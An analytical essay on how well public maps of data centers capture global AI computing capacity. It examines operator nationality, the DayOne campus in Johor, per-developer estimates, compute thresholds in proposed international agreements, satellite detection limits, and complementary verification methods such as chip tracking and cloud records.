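Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Two governments may therefore claim authority over a data center that is in one country and has an operator from another.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States from public sources, up to the third quarter of 2024, and records each operator's nationality. Because few projects disclose their chips, it uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity.

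US companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the value. Chinese companies operated 5% of the value and domestic companies 11%. The remaining 36% had no identified operator. The paper then adds the computing inside the United States, which it puts at 54% of the world's, to the US-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 76%

The same sum gives 80% for projects described as AI, where US companies operated 56% of the value.

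The 76% figure is conservative because it counts every unidentified operator as non-American. If US companies had the same share of the unidentified projects as of the identified ones, about three-quarters, the total would be 89%. Underreporting of projects in China biases the figure upward, because those projects are less likely to have a US operator. The 54% is Synergy Research Group's figure for the capacity of hyperscale data centers, not for AI chips. Using Epoch AI's trade-based shares instead, and counting all computing in China as out of reach, would give 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82%, for AI.

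Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it runs the facility or provides cloud services, so Equinix, a colocation landlord, is on the same list as Amazon. Landlords and cloud providers can do different things for a government. At the invented Harbor Halls, the landlord Harbor could identify Northlight as its tenant or cut off the power, but only Northlight would have records of what Quill did with the chips.

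National labels on projects can also mislead. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, companies rather than states appear to own most of the projects that Nvidia calls sovereign AI.

### DayOne's campus in Johor

The fifth-largest site by IT power on Epoch AI's 96-site list is a campus in Johor, Malaysia, whose landlord is the colocation company DayOne. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus has 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100-equivalents. The entry gives the chip owner as unknown and lists no user.

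The size estimate rests on evidence of mixed quality:

| Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents | Basis for counting them as operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | DayOne's own figures |
| 3 to 6 | 190 MW | 248,000 | They looked complete in January 2026 |
| 7 to 10 | 233 MW | 302,000 | Expected schedule, based on their state in April 2026 |

More than half of the computing depends on an assumption that construction would take another three months and that reaching full capacity would take three more. Epoch AI also infers that the chips are H100s and the newer B300s. If H100s filled all ten buildings, the total would be about 326,000 H100-equivalents.

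Epoch AI excludes three older buildings on the campus from the estimate because the newer phase was reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. Any AI chips that have since been installed in the older buildings would not be counted, even though the campus is on the map.

Little is public about DayOne's tenants. A trade-press article on BeBeez says DayOne has partnered with Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but it doesn't tie the arrangement to a building, and DayOne has another large campus in Johor, at Kempas. The article also notes that data center companies often lease out one another's services, so even the landlord may not know who the final user is.

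If the arrangement applied to the whole Nusajaya campus, and Oracle owned the chips, the campus's 584,000 H100-equivalents would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. That capacity is about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Public evidence doesn't support assigning the site to any of the three companies' home countries, so a national comparison should list its location as Malaysia and its ownership and use as unknown.

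Under new US rules, whether a data center needs a license will depend partly on who its tenants are. In November 2026, the United States announced that exporters would need licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that are not headquartered in the United States. Data centers in third countries would also need a license before supplying significant AI computing to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The rules take effect 90 days after official publication.

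Enforcing curbs on Nvidia chips requires information that even the host government lacks. On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked the United States for a list of the buyers.

### The computing of one developer

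Adding up mapped sites underestimates the computing power used by a developer that rents, because the maps omit some sites and don't name the users of others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't correct this because it tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them.

Shared sites can instead make a developer's total too high. OpenAI probably shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft, and crediting the whole site to OpenAI would add an amount equal to 45% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's actual share of the site could be anywhere from none to all of it.

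Tentative labels can also cause errors in estimates of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of 199,000 H100-equivalents, about 12% of the developer's estimated total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, so the error from a wrong label would grow too.

Company disclosures avoid most of these problems. The 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 includes any unmapped halls. But disclosures have to be interpreted, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's figure refers to IT power. If it refers to total facility power, which is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as high, the estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents would fall to between 1.2 and 1.4 million.

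Disclosures are therefore the better starting point for a developer's total. Site records are still needed to work out where the computing is and which government could regulate it.

### How many sites a rule would cover

Several proposed agreements on AI set a limit on computing speed, above which a cluster would need monitoring or a license, or would be illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten collected these thresholds. Dividing each by the speed of an H100 gives the size of cluster it would catch:

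| Threshold | H100-equivalents | IT power, if all are H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (monitoring) | 16 | 23 kW |
| 10¹⁷ operations per second (license) | about 50 | 73 kW |
| 10¹⁸ operations per second (license) | about 500 | 0.7 MW |
| 10¹⁹ operations per second (ban) | about 5,000 | 7 MW |
| 10²⁰ operations per second (ban) | about 50,000 | 73 MW |

These conversions assume 8-bit operations; for 16-bit operations, the number of chips and the power would double. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁰ operations per second as a reporting threshold for cloud companies' clusters, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. xAI's cluster in Atlanta, with about 11,500 H100-equivalents, would be well over the 10¹⁹ limit and well under 10²⁰.

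Only the highest threshold is close to the sizes that current maps cover. Whether satellites could find data centers at the lower thresholds depends largely on the claim that they reliably detect those above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten base this claim on an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

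The test had no examples between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where detection starts to fail. The real limit could be lower than 10 MW, as the paper acknowledges. The success rate also covers only real data centers, so it doesn't count false alarms, which matter in a search of a whole country. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers above 10 MW among a million large buildings, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It would flag all 1,000 data centers, along with about 10,000 other buildings.

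The paper supports the limit by comparing the space and cooling that sites of different sizes need. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. A 1 MW site has air-cooled chillers that look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

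That argument works for a purpose-built site but much less well for colocation and converted buildings. By the paper's figures, 43% of US commercial buildings above about 200,000 square feet have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so cooling towers on a large shared building would not stand out. Even a correct detection shows only that the building is a data center, so it would have missed xAI's 17 MW in Atlanta.

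Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but by Epoch AI's figures a site of that size holds about 6,900 if it uses H100s and 12,000 if it uses B200s.

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These ranges give a rough idea of how many buildings an inspector might have to consider. The first is probably too low, because the data lacked many companies' private data centers and Chinese sites. Both ranges include data centers without AI chips and predate most of the AI building boom.

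No comparable count exists for AI sites. Coverage by capacity doesn't provide one, because the missing 18 GW or so could be in a few large sites or many small ones:

| Average size of unmapped sites | Unmapped sites | Share of all AI sites on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 160 MW, like the mapped ones | about 115 | 46% |
| 50 MW | about 370 | 21% |
| 10 MW | about 1,840 | 5% |

A map that covers nearly half of the world's AI computing could therefore include only one in twenty AI sites. Site counts also depend on how sites are defined. If a developer spread 80 MW evenly over ten buildings and each building counted as a separate site, none would reach a 10 MW threshold.

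### The outdated 15% figure

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, says that Epoch AI had located 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. It mistakenly combines the 15% share from November 2025 with the chip total from March 2026, when Epoch AI had already located 26%.

For every unit of computing on the map, 5.7 units are missing at 15% coverage and 1.2 at the current 46%. At that higher coverage, open-source mapping looks much more useful as a starting point for an agreement than the paper suggests.

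But the amount of unmapped computing has probably grown. It was about 12.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2025, including chips not yet installed. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock has grown at that rate since March, it reached about 38 million H100-equivalents by early December, and an unmapped share of 54% would be about 20 million.

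The new figure also doesn't change the paper's main conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller sites are harder to detect, and Epoch AI's rising coverage comes mostly from large ones. The paper's rough limit on the largest possible hidden cluster doesn't use the map. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI hadn't traced to a particular company, guess that further work could trace most of them, and conclude that about a million remain unaccounted for. This limit is weaker than it looks, because a company with a known number of chips could still put some of them in an undisclosed building.

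### Two readings of rising coverage

The rise in coverage may mean that most of the gap exists because the mapping is unfinished. Coverage jumped when Epoch AI expanded the project in 2026, and nothing suggests that the sites became easier to find. Many of the missing chips also belong to the five giant companies, and a good part of those are probably on large campuses that could be found with more staff time.

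The small rise in coverage between September 16 and December 3 is weaker evidence than it appears for the other reading, that the sites easiest to find have already been mapped. The list grew from 86 sites to nearly 100 in that time, while coverage rose by only two percentage points. But at 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's stock would have grown about 22% in those 11 weeks, so mapped capacity had to grow about 27% to gain two points. Some of that growth took place at sites already on the list. The two-point gain is also small compared with the wide interval around the estimate.

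A better argument for the second reading is that Epoch AI mostly prioritizes the largest sites, so the remaining sites will tend to be smaller, and shared halls and refitted buildings will make up more of the remainder. If these accounted for 20 percentage points of the current 54-point gap, they would make up 37% of the gap today and all of it once coverage reached 80%.

Coverage has probably risen so far mostly because Epoch AI has been working through a backlog of unlisted sites, and clearing the rest could raise it a good deal further. Most of the sites still missing would then be the hard cases. Future updates could test this. If newly added sites are mostly large campuses that opened long before Epoch AI listed them, the backlog is still substantial. If they are mostly small or brand new, the backlog of large sites is running out.

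### Proposed complements to mapping

Verification researchers plan to combine maps with other methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that use AI chips' own security features, devices attached to the chips, and people with inside knowledge. It treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. The Federation of American Scientists study is more optimistic about satellite images but also describes them as one of several methods.

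| Proposal | Gap it would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Sites missing from the map | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Suppliers' sales records | Unknown chip buyers | Resale, final location and users |
| Physical inspections | Wrong chip counts, including in shared buildings | Sites that nobody has declared or found |
| Cloud billing records and customer checks | Unknown users | Companies' private computing, customers who split their orders |
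| Power monitoring | Unseen sites with large loads | Whether the load is AI, sites that make their own power |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Concealed sites | Small sites with few staff |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain has few companies and because a training run could be distributed over sites with, say, 5,000 chips each. Five thousand H100s need about 7 MW, and satellites have not proved reliable at finding data centers that small.

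Tracking would not cover chips already sold, so inspectors would have to start from what countries declare. That problem would shrink if the stock of chips kept growing. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, chips from before the start date would make up 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two. An agreement that also limited chip production would lose this advantage.

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave. In a shared building, they could also see which halls contain AI servers. Another proposal is to verify each chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This could reveal only the general area, which would be enough to correct estimates of each country's share of AI chips but not to tell apart two neighboring campuses. The method would also fail if someone extracted the chip's secret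 key.

Cloud companies' existing records are the most practical source for identifying unknown tenants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of billing data and other cloud records as deployable now, and customer identity checks as feasible in the near term. Northlight's bills would name Quill even though no permit or satellite image does. ChinaTalk calls for similar customer checks so that the US government can measure China's use of foreign data centers. A customer could get around these checks by splitting its work among several cloud companies, unless the companies or a regulator combined the records.

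Power monitoring is also available now, but only for coarse detection. A constant 10 MW load could come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods misclassify other work as AI training. Metering built into the chips would be far more precise, but would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely enough.

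Whistleblower programs need no new technology and are among the few proposals aimed directly at concealment. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret campus with hundreds of workers would be risky to run, but a few rented rows in a colocation building might need only a handful of people, and the landlord's staff could work beside the servers every day without knowing what the servers compute.
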